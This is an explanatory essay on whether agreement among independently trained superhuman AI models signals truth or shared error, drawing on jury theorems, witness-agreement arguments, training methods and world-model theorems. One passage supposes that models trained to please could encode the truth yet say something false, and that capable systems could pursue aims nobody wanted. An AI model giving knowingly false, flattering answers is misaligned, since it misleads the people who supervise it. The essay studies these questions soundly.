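# Whether Independently Trained Superhuman Models Would Converge on Truth or on Shared Errors

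## The question, and why it has no direct test

AI systems now outperform the best human experts at some tasks, and several companies build such systems separately. When two of these systems give the same answer, people tend to take the agreement as a sign that the answer is right, as they would if two doctors independently reached the same diagnosis. AI safety researchers have not settled whether this inference holds for AI systems, especially for answers that no human can check.

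Suppose a mathematician gives an unsolved problem to three models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three return the same answer, each with an argument too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Real events have come close to this. According to ai-paper-delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*, an OpenAI model solved an open problem from a collection kept by the research institute Epoch AI, and models from Anthropic and Google then solved it too. In that case, a person could still check the work. Will Brian, the mathematician who had contributed the problem, confirmed the first solution.

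In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs, about four hours apart, of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The conjecture is that some algebraic expressions that are easy to write down cannot be calculated efficiently. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at some key steps, according to 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Anthropic wrote in its documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", as quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

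Two explanations fit agreement of this kind. The answer may be true, and the models may have reached it because each is good at finding truths of that sort. Or they may all have gone wrong in the same way, having come out of similar training on similar material. A mathematics professor ran into the second situation in 2025. At the edge of current research, the professor wrote in an essay reposted as todayheadline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*, every model consulted made the same subtle mistake. The professor noticed because the professor knew the field better than the models did. Someone without that knowledge, polling one model after another, would have grown more confident and stayed just as wrong. (Luck can produce agreement as well, most easily where there are few answers to choose from. On a yes-or-no question, any two models that are both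 wrong necessarily agree.)

The difference matters to anyone who has to supervise a model, such as a developer deciding what to train it on or a doctor deciding whether to follow its advice. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" If models that agree are usually right, a second model can serve as a check on the first. If their agreement mostly reflects shared mistakes, a second model raises confidence but does little to catch errors, and a developer who trains new models on the agreed answers will pass the mistakes on.

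A system is superhuman at a task if it does that task better than the best humans. It can still make errors at that task. For example, a chess program that beats every grandmaster can lose to another program. A system that is superhuman at one task can also fail at a similar one.

### How the systems learn

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its training begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict text. The developer collects text from the web, books and program code, and cuts it into short pieces. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the piece that did come next. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network reproduces grammar, facts and styles of argument,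 along with mistakes that are common in the text. Nothing in this stage favours a true sentence over a false one that people write equally often.

A good predictor of text is not yet a useful assistant, so people next rate or rank the model's answers. Developers typically train a second network to predict those ratings, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. They also train the model on mathematics and programming problems whose results can be checked. A program compares each result with a stored answer or runs the code against tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a score instead of an example to copy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model that the company released in September 2026, credits pre-training, reinforcement learning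 and alignment (work on making a model behave as people intend). A supervision signal is any information used to judge or train a model, such as a label, a human rating, a test result or another model's agreement.

Programs for chess and Go can learn without human text. In self-play, a program trains on games it plays against itself, starting from little more than the rules. A network estimates which side is winning and which moves are worth considering, and a search procedure uses those estimates to look ahead and choose a move. After the game, the training program adjusts the network's weights so that its estimates fit the result and the moves the search favoured. The rules determine the winner, so the result doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. Other game programs start from records of human games or use evaluation rules written by people.

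### What separate runs can share

Models are independently trained if each comes from its own training run, with no weights or outputs copied between runs. Independence is a matter of degree, because runs can have a lot in common even if nobody meant to connect them.

The most obvious overlap is data. Developers of language models all draw on the public web, so a misconception that is widespread there can enter every model. They also tend to use the same architecture (the design of the network), and if that design handles some kind of pattern badly, every developer's models may share the weakness. The objective, which is whatever the training program rewards, can also be the same. Two runs that reward predicting text both reward predicting popular errors. Game programs that share no human data may still share an objective and a search method.

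Human raters are another source of shared errors. Companies can hire raters from the same pool or give them similar instructions, and even unconnected raters may be prone to the same misjudgements. Fluent writing is likely to mislead many of them. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI-written arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong, so a rater who judges arguments by how convincing they look will reward some bad ones.

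Models also become less independent when one is trained on another's outputs. A company can do this deliberately by training its model on another model's answers, but it can also happen unintentionally, when text written by earlier models circulates on the web and ends up in later training data.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these a given pair of models has in common, and coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models in pairs, using the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two models from Meta, one built on a close relative of the other, gave the same answer to 97% of those questions. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of theirs, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two.

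### Agreement, accuracy and shared error

Agreement means that two or more models give the same answer to the same question. It is easy to confuse with accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The invented results below illustrate the difference, using two models and ten questions with four options each.

| Question | Correct answer | Model X | Model Y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
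| 1 | b | b | b | both right |
| 2 | d | d | d | both right |
| 3 | a | a | a | both right |
| 4 | c | c | c | both right |
| 5 | a | a | a | both right |
| 6 | b | b | b | both right |
| 7 | d | a | d | only Y right |
| 8 | c | a | a | same wrong answer |
| 9 | b | d | d | same wrong answer |
| 10 | a | c | b | different wrong answers |

Model X is right on six of the ten questions (60%) and Y on seven (70%). They agree on eight (80%). A supervisor who cannot see the second column cannot tell questions 8 and 9 from the first six, and will be wrong on two of the eight if they accept every agreed answer.

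Error correlation is the degree to which models fail on the same questions more often than their accuracies would predict by chance. X fails on 40% of the questions and Y on 30%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 12% of the questions (0.4 × 0.3), or roughly one in ten. Here they both fail on three in ten. A shared error also requires the models to give the same wrong answer, as they do on questions 8 and 9. The same-wrong-answer rate is the share of questions both get wrong on which this happens, here two out of three.

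These quantities can vary independently. Suppose Y's three mistakes were on questions 1 to 3. Its accuracy would still be 70%, but the models would agree on only three questions, and all three agreed answers would be correct. If instead the mistakes stayed where they are but the models always gave different wrong answers, they would fail together as often as before, yet every answer they agreed on would be correct. The danger for a supervisor who relies on agreement is that models will give the same wrong answer to the same question.

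Real models often do this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to tell which one.

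All such figures depend on an answer key, the list of answers that a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) counts as correct, and the key may contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a question with ten options on which all 37 models tested chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. This may be an extreme case of shared error, or the models may have been right and the key wrong. The count alone is not enough to tell which.

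### Why nobody can run the test directly

A direct test would put questions that no human can answer to several independently trained superhuman models and count how often the answers they agree on are correct. That count requires ground truth, meaning correct answers established by a method that does not rely on the models being judged. Nobody has ground truth for these questions. Human experts cannot supply it, because the questions were chosen to be beyond them, and another model's answers would be open to the same doubt as the answers being tested.

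The stock of hard questions with known answers is also shrinking. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, to be difficult for AI systems to exhaust quickly. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its hardest part, Tier 4, by condensing weeks of research into problems with answers a computer could check. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on Tier 4. In September 2026, Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Astra scored 97.6%.

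The answer key had needed corrections by then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, the update corrected 12 problems and removed 7. According to QbitAI, Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. If the mathematicians reviewed only the flagged problems, they would have missed any error that the answer key shared with both models.

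None of this makes the models superhuman at mathematics in general. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and required a proof for each. Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%.

Mechanical proof-checking comes closest to an exception. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, he released about 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could take in. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and expressed full confidence in the result, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Programmers have written the core of the checker several times in different languages. Agreement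 between these versions is good evidence because their job is simple and fully specified, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

Even so, Lean verifies only the statement encoded in it, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution. Confirmation also takes time. By 30 November, the Lean community had confirmed one of at least 12 claimed proofs, according to a count by the site MLQ.ai, repeated in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (Леви, *Математика с ИИ ускорилась*).

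Most questions people want answered have no such checker. No program can certify that a drug will prove safe over thirty years or that a policy is wise. Testers can't safely assume that the agreement they measure on checkable questions carries over to the rest. Developers can train models on the outcomes of checkable questions, so the models may have had the most correction there. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made a related point to Quanta Magazine about experiments in which models debate each other. She said the questions used had clearly right or wrong answers, which many real questions lack. Skill at answering clear-cut questions may well transfer to the others, but testers would have to establish that as part of a direct test.

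Researchers therefore have to use substitutes for the missing answers. With probability theory, they can assume how accurate the models are and how dependent their errors are, then calculate how likely an agreed answer is to be true. They can also look at what training rewards and infer what the finished models will tend to get right. Philosophers have long asked whether truth simply is what ideal inquirers would agree on, which replaces actual models with perfect ones. The history of science provides cases of human investigators who worked apart and whose answers later generations could check. Researchers can also examine a neural network's representations, the lists of numbers by which it encodes inputs, and calculate representational similarity, a score for how alike two networks' encodings of the same inputs are. Similar encodings then serve as a stand-in for a shared understanding of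 the world, but two networks can also be alike in their errors. Experimenters who choose the laws behind their data know the truth that the models are supposed to find, but the world they create is much simpler than the real one. Game engines are already superhuman, and for some positions researchers can compare them with perfect play, meaning moves that exhaustive calculation has proven best. Tests of language models against an answer key measure shared errors directly, but only on questions whose answers people already have. Trials of agreement as a check come closest to the supervisor's position, because the experimenters know the answer and withhold it from a judge, who has to decide with the models' help.

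## What agreement proves: the probability argument

The usual reason for trusting agreement is that a question with one right answer can have many wrong ones. Two people who know the capital of Australia will both say Canberra, while two people who are guessing could name any of several cities. If their answers match, a likely explanation is that both of them know. But people who don't know the capital tend to say Sydney, so two of them can also agree and both be wrong.

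Suppose that two models each answer 70% of questions correctly, and that every question has ten options. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of the questions (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the nine wrong options, two wrong answers will match one time in nine, which is 1% of all questions. The models therefore agree on 50% of all questions and are both right on 49%, so an agreed answer is correct 98% of the time, compared with 70% for either model's answer alone.

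The same calculation gives 84% with two options and more than 99.9% with a thousand. This is why a match on a long number or an unusual formula seems much more convincing than a match on a yes-or-no question.

This all assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly, which is rarely true. Suppose one wrong option is so tempting that, when both models fail, they give the same answer 60% of the time. They then give the same wrong answer on 5.4% of questions (0.09 × 0.6), and an agreed answer is correct 90% of the time. Suppose also that the models find the same questions hard, so they fail together on 20% of all questions instead of 9%. Each model still fails on 30%, so each fails alone on 10%, and both are right on 60%. They give the same wrong answer on 12%, and an agreed answer is correct 83% of the time.

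| Assumption | Both right | Same wrong answer | Agree | Agreed answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, spread evenly | 49% | 1% | 50% | 98% |
| Wrong answers coincide 60% of the time | 49% | 5.4% | 54.4% | 90% |
| Models also fail together on 20% of questions | 60% | 12% | 72% | 83% |
| One model is a copy of the other | 70% | 30% | 100% | 70% |

Write *a* for each model's accuracy, *f* for the share of questions on which both fail, and *s* for the same-wrong-answer rate. Both models are right on a share 2*a* − 1 + *f* of the questions, and the chance that an agreed answer is correct is

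(2*a* − 1 + *f*) / (2*a* − 1 + *f* + *sf*).

The number of options affects the result only through *s*. If a shared cause pushes both models toward one particular mistake, adding more options won't make them disagree. The table also shows that agreement becomes more common as it becomes less informative, so a supervisor who saw only the rate of agreement might find the trend encouraging.

The 60% is invented, and real rates can be higher. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found a rate of 87% on its legal questions. But the bigger unknown for a supervisor is *a*. If the models are right on only 30% of a harder set of questions, fail independently and choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, an agreed answer is correct 23% of the time. Nobody knows whether *a* is closer to 70% or to 30% on questions that can't be checked.

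### Larger panels

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out a jury theorem for yes-or-no questions settled by majority vote. If all voters have the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters approaches infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased toward the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most will land on the correct side.

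A majority can be highly accurate even when each voter is only somewhat better than chance. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11, 93% in a group of 51 and 98% in a group of 101. Accuracy grows much more slowly with group size when voters are barely better than chance. If each is right 51% of the time, the majority is right only 74% of the time even in a group of 1,001.

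List and Goodin also proved a version for questions with many options, where the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. Each voter then needs only to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. If there are *k* options and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, being right slightly more often than 1 in *k* is enough. In their example with five options, each voter chooses the correct one 35% of the time and the most popular wrong one 20% of the time. Each voter is therefore wrong 65% of the time, but a group of 51 puts the correct option first 88% of the time.

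The theorem applies equally when the most popular answer is wrong, because enlarging a panel makes whichever answer its members individually favour more likely to win. In another of List and Goodin's examples, voters choose the correct option 40% of the time and two wrong ones 35% and 25% of the time, and 1,001 voters put the correct option first in 96.5% of cases. If the 40% option is instead a popular misconception and the 35% option is the truth, the misconception wins in 96.5% of cases by the same arithmetic.

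### Jurors who have seen the same evidence

Condorcet's conclusion that a huge crowd is almost infallible strikes most people as too good to be true, and the problem is the condition that votes be independent. Even if voters never communicate, their votes can be correlated through a common cause, such as having read the same misleading newspaper.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, reformulated the theorem to account for this problem. In Condorcet's version, the truth influences each vote directly, as though every juror had found a separate clue, whereas in theirs the truth influences a single body of evidence, which then influences the votes. In their example, we know that a defendant is guilty and then learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. We would naturally conclude that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh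 juror will probably vote to acquit as well. Under Condorcet's assumption, the first ten votes would not help us predict the eleventh.

Dietrich and List define the ideal interpretation of a body of evidence as the verdict a perfect reasoner would reach from it without knowing the truth. A competent juror matches that verdict more than half the time. They proved that as the jury grows, the chance that the majority matches the ideal interpretation approaches 100%, but the chance that it matches the truth approaches the chance that the ideal interpretation is correct. For example, if an innocent person's hair blew onto the crime scene and makes them look guilty, adding jurors makes a wrongful conviction more likely.

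The benefit of adding jurors runs out quickly. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, that the evidence misleads in 10% of cases, and that each juror interprets it ideally 70% of the time. One guilty vote makes guilt 66% probable. Five unanimous votes raise that to 89%, and no number of votes can raise it above 90%. Dietrich and List point out that if a court requires 95% certainty, a unanimous jury of ten million could not justify a conviction.

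Training text is the closest thing language models have to a shared body of evidence, so models trained on most of the same web pages resemble jurors who heard the same witnesses. Combining their answers can cancel out mistakes in interpreting the text that arise in individual training runs, but it can't correct an error that the text supports. The theorem doesn't determine how much of a model's error is of each kind.

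The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Condorcet's theorem usually can't be rescued by looking only at questions of a particular kind, so that the common causes are held fixed and the votes are independent. Independence becomes more plausible as the circumstances are specified more narrowly, but some of those circumstances will be traps, such as cases where witnesses seem honest but lie. In a trap, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger group does worse. If voters are right only 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of 101 of them will be right about 2% of the time. Across all circumstances, larger groups can still be more reliable on average if voters are competent more often than they are misled, but even very large groups remain fallible.

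The encyclopedia considers a possible exception, in which every voter can produce new and independent evidence. Several doctors might each run their own test on a patient, for example, but something about the patient's body could spoil all of the tests. AI systems that ran their own experiments would be better placed than systems that had only read the same reports, but a faulty instrument design or a common way of analysing data could still mislead all of them. Mathematics differs in another way, since logic settles whether a proposition is true, and anyone who reasons well enough can in principle discover the answer. Mathematicians who vote on a conjecture can still all be wrong, because the same false step may convince each of them.

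### When unanimity lowers confidence

In Dietrich and List's model, more agreement eventually stops helping. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that it can do harm. The paper begins with a Roman-era clay pot dug up in Britain, which is equally likely to have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element found in British clay is wrong 30% of the time. However, 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element during production, and the test comes back positive for 90% of those pots, wherever they were made.

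The first five positive tests raise the probability that the pot is British to a peak of about 95%, and further positives lower it. An ordinary British pot passes each test only 70% of the time, so a long unbroken run of positives is more typical of a pot with the additive, for which the test reveals nothing about origin. If the positives continue indefinitely, the probability returns to its starting value of 50%.

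The same calculation applies to witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. Gunn and colleagues took error rates from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime. Witnesses missed the culprit 48% of the time, and the researchers estimated that a witness would pick a given innocent suspect 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are so badly run that nearly every witness picks the suspect, guilty or not, confidence in the suspect's guilt never reaches 95% and declines once more than three witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is that bad, ten witnesses who agree provide less evidence of guilt than three.

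Ancient Jewish law had a rule of this kind. In most capital cases, the Sanhedrin sat as a court of 23 judges, and it acquitted a defendant whom all 23 found guilty. Conviction required 13 to 22 guilty votes. Gunn and colleagues found that the rule has a sound statistical basis under plausible error rates, though they caution that the judges talked to one another and so did not vote independently.

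The same effect occurs for the models with ten options and 70% accuracy. Suppose that on 1% of questions every model shares a misconception and gives the same wrong answer. On the other 99%, their errors are independent and evenly spread, as in the calculation that led to 98%. Twenty models will then all be right on about 0.08% of questions (0.99 × 0.7²⁰) and all share the misconception on 1%. When all twenty agree, they are therefore far more likely to share the misconception than to be right.

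The table shows the chance that a unanimous answer is correct, including for more accurate models. (The accuracies apply to questions without a shared misconception.)

| Accuracy of each model | 2 models | 3 models | 10 models | 20 models | More likely wrong than right from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96% | 97% | 74% | 7% | 13 models |
| 90% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 92% | 44 models |
| 95% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 90 models |

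Higher accuracy delays the fall because accurate models often agree simply by all being correct. Twenty models that are each right 95% of the time will all be right on more than a third of questions, so their unanimity isn't suspicious. Superhuman models would presumably be this accurate on many questions within their range, but only 70% accurate, or worse, at the edge of it. Greater accuracy still can't raise the figure above 99%, because the misconception is present on 1% of questions regardless.

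It would be a mistake to apply the 7% figure to real models, because it relies heavily on the assumption that, outside the misconception, every question is equally hard and the models succeed independently. Suppose instead that 40% of questions are so easy that every model gets them right, and that each model has a 50% chance on the rest. Average accuracy is still 70%. But because all twenty models agree correctly on the easy questions, a unanimous answer is now correct about 98% of the time, even with the same 1% risk of a shared misconception, and the fall almost disappears.

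The calculation also assumes that a shared misconception affects every model. A single dissenter would then prove that there was no shared misconception, and the other nineteen would almost certainly be right. That reasoning is unsafe for real models, because some may escape a mistake that most of them make. Gunn and colleagues also show that if the test on a contaminated pot still carried a little information about its origin, confidence would rise, dip and then slowly rise again as results accumulated. Enough evidence can overcome a shared bias unless the bias completely removes the evidence's connection with the truth.

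Even after these adjustments, a small probability of shared error matters more as the number of agreeing models grows. With two or three models, a 1% chance that they share a misconception lowers confidence only slightly. When many models agree, that 1% accounts for nearly all the remaining doubt, and adding another model from the same background does not reduce it.

### Coherent stories and independent witnesses

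Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for coherentism, the view that a belief is justified if it fits well with a person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes this from the view that coherence makes a belief true, which modern coherentists typically do not accept. They therefore need another reason to think that coherent beliefs tend to be true, and a natural place to look is the agreement of witnesses.

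The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made the classic argument in the 1940s. If several witnesses tell the same story without having conferred, their agreement can make it highly probable even if none of them is trustworthy alone. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* illustrates this with a case in which the probabilities can be calculated. Smith is one of ten suspects, and the initial probability that he is guilty is 10%. Suppose that each witness has a 20% chance of naming the real criminal and otherwise picks an innocent suspect at random. One witness who names Smith raises the probability of his guilt to 20%. Two who independently name him raise it to 36%, three to 56% and five to 86%.

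Now suppose that the witnesses are guessing, so that each names the real criminal 10% of the time. The probability that Smith is guilty stays at 10% even if a hundred of them name him. Agreement can only strengthen a connection that each witness already has with the truth. Erik Olsson, a philosopher at Lund University and a leading critic of coherentism, stresses that Lewis's argument requires the witnesses to be both individually credible and independent. Someone who appeals to coherence to establish that a source is credible can't assume either.

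*Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* distinguishes this dispute from a related one about whether greater coherence means a greater probability of truth, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argued that no general ranking of stories by coherence can guarantee this, and Olsson reached a similar conclusion by another route. Bovens and Hartmann compared sets of reports that are equally probable before anyone testifies. In some cases, which set is more probable afterwards depends on how reliable the witnesses are. Their reliability does not change the content of the reports, and so does not change how well they fit together, which means coherence alone cannot settle which set to believe.

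Models now produce long arguments. Suppose two models give proofs that match in many details. The match is unlikely to be luck, because unrelated proofs could differ in so many ways. It is much weaker evidence against a common source, since two models that learned the same flawed technique from the same papers would also match in detail. To rule out a common source, a supervisor needs to know something about how the models reached their answers, which may not be clear from the answers themselves.

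### Recovering a minority's right answer

If most of a panel shares a misconception, a vote will select it. Giving confident votes more weight may not help, because people who hold a misconception can be as sure as people who know better. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that can sometimes find the right answer anyway. Each person answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. The rule then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

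Suppose we ask 100 people whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sixty say yes, and on average they predict that 90% of the group will agree. The forty who say no know that "yes" is a common mistake, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction across the group is 82% for yes and 18% for no. "No" actually gets 40% of the vote, much more than predicted, so the rule selects it even though it lost the vote.

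The method works because people who know the right answer can often predict that others will get it wrong, while people who get it wrong seldom expect others to answer differently. Suppose voters are asked whether Sydney is the capital. "Yes" might get 95% of the vote in a world where it is true and 60% in a world where it is false. People who are unsure which world they live in will predict a share between the two. The actual share is the one for the world they live in, so the true answer gets more votes than predicted and the false one gets fewer. Prelec and colleagues showed that their rule selects the best answer under reasonable assumptions about how voters behave, and that picking the most popular or the most confident answer fails under the same assumptions.

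They also tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. According to MIT News, it made 21.3% fewer errors than simple majority voting and 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence. These gains are useful, but most of the errors remained.

In principle, someone could use the same rule with a panel of AI models. When the majority is wrong, a minority often has the right answer, as happened on most such questions in the Colombian law test. But the models would have to predict one another's answers, and those with the right answer would have to expect the others' mistake. A model that is right by luck would have no reason to expect it. And if every model has the same misconception, there are no dissenting votes for the rule to use.

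## Arguments from training: what pulls models toward truth or toward a common mistake

The calculations so far took the models' accuracy and their shared misconceptions as given. Both are products of training, so another way into the question is to ask which beliefs training rewards. (A model's belief, here, is whatever in its weights determines how it answers a kind of question. Nothing depends on whether the model has a mind.)

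### Truth as an attractor

An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many different starting points, as marbles dropped anywhere in a bowl end up at the bottom. Some AI safety researchers think that true beliefs are an attractor for capable systems. If they are right, companies could start from different data and designs and still end up with models that agree, because the models would all tend toward the same truth rather than toward different errors among the many possible ones.

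Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a well-known version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that questions about what the environment is really like have close to a single answer, and that even simple training will push a system toward it: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." Suppose a model has learned that a sorting command changes the original list, when it actually returns a sorted copy. Programs that rely on this belief will fail their tests, and training will make the model less likely to write them. Even if two companies' models picked up the mistake from different web forums, the tests would push both toward the same correct belief.

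Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares extended the argument from facts to ways of thinking. He describes good capabilities as "something like an attractor well", because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. He compares these lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which hold whatever people are counting. A bad habit of reasoning, such as ignoring how common a disease is before diagnosing it, would cause errors in many subjects, so feedback from any of them could help correct it.

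Both men argued that AI is dangerous because a system's beliefs have an attractor but its goals do not, so training could produce a system that understands the world very well and has aims nobody wanted. The lack of an attractor for goals also matters for agreement between models. If training has taught two models to give the answer people like to hear, both may encode the truth and still say something false.

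Critics doubt that there is a single set of correct reasoning principles for models to converge on, or at least that it would pull them strongly. Probability theory leaves basic questions about knowledge unanswered, attempts to design agents that act only on what they can prove run into paradoxes, and nobody has stated the scientific method precisely enough to settle every dispute. If such principles existed, one might expect people to have found more of them by now. This objection seems weaker for particular answers than for foundations, since mathematicians who disagree about what numbers are still get the same sums.

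A more damaging reply is that training changes a model's weights only through the score its developers chose, so what actually happens in the world can correct a model's belief only if the score depends on it. If an answer key contains a false answer, training penalises the true answer as strongly as it would penalise a mistake.

Even then, the belief has to make a noticeable difference. At about 30 kilometres per second, the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is off by less than one part in a hundred million. Models trained only on data about objects moving that slowly could all learn Newton's formula and all fail near the speed of light.

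### What the world-model theorems prove

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind formalize part of the attractor argument. Both show that a sufficiently successful agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal, must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered agents that keep performing well when conditions change. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so making good decisions immediately requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A causal model contains this kind of information, recording which variables influence which others and with what probabilities.

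Correlations alone are not enough to establish what causes what. Medical records might show that fever and infection tend to occur together, and a model could predict those records equally well whether it assumed that infection causes fever or the reverse. The two assumptions lead to different predictions once a nurse gives every patient a drug that lowers fever. If fever caused infection, the infections should clear up too, but they remain because infection causes fever.

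The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose, in a simplified case, that drug A is better than drug B by 3 points of health for infected patients, and that B is better by some unknown amount for everyone else. We tell the agent what share of a ward is infected, without saying which patients, and vary that share until the agent switches drugs. If it switches at 40%, the drugs must be equally good at that share, so the unknown amount is 2 points (0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2). Richens and Everitt proved that enough such queries recover every causal link and probability that bears on the agent's success. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links.

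The theorem requires a lot of the agent:

- It must perform well under every change that acts on a single variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of such changes.
- Its decision must not itself alter the part of the environment that determines success. This fits diagnosis and prediction better than chess or surgery, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove the restriction.
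- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the result can fail in a few finely balanced environments.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is told what has changed. This makes the task easier, so an agent that adapts without being told must have learned at least as much.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied new goals rather than new conditions. Their environment is a set of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the door, then open it, then find the engineer", or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

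Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens with some unknown probability. We ask it to choose between two bets on the next 100 pushes, that the door will open at most *k* times or that it will open more than *k* times. For small *k*, a competent robot bets on "more than". If it changes its bet when *k* reaches about 30, its behaviour implies that the door opens on roughly 30% of pushes. Richens and colleagues proved that choices like this determine every transition probability *P* in the environment, with an error of at most

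√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)).

For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the bound is 24 percentage points at depth 11, 7.5 at depth 101 and 2.4 at depth 1,001. Two agents that both meet the 2.4-point bound could differ by no more than 5 points, however differently their developers trained them. The theorem supports convergence in the sense that the agents resemble each other because each is accurate about the world.

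The guarantee is weak for rare events. An agent with a 10% failure rate at depth 101 could misestimate the probability of a 0.1% event by almost 0.5 percentage points, so a model in which the event never happens would satisfy the bound. A whole group of successful agents could therefore ignore the same unlikely disaster.

The argument also doesn't cover short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at reaching goals in a single step while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. An agent has to learn them only when its goals take several steps.

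The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and never chooses at random, that the probabilities don't change over time, and that there are finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The last condition excludes mistakes that cannot be undone. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that randomise. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, and the guarantee on the recovered model is weaker. The paper also shows that the result holds for agents that succeed at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

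Real agents may fail completely at some goals and do well at others, in which case the worst-case bound is useless. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny.

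Two agents that satisfy these theorems need not agree about everything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for several different things, and that such a model does not have to capture every aspect of the environment. Richens and colleagues use the term only to mean a way to predict the results of each action. They also caution that their theorem shows only that this information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense.

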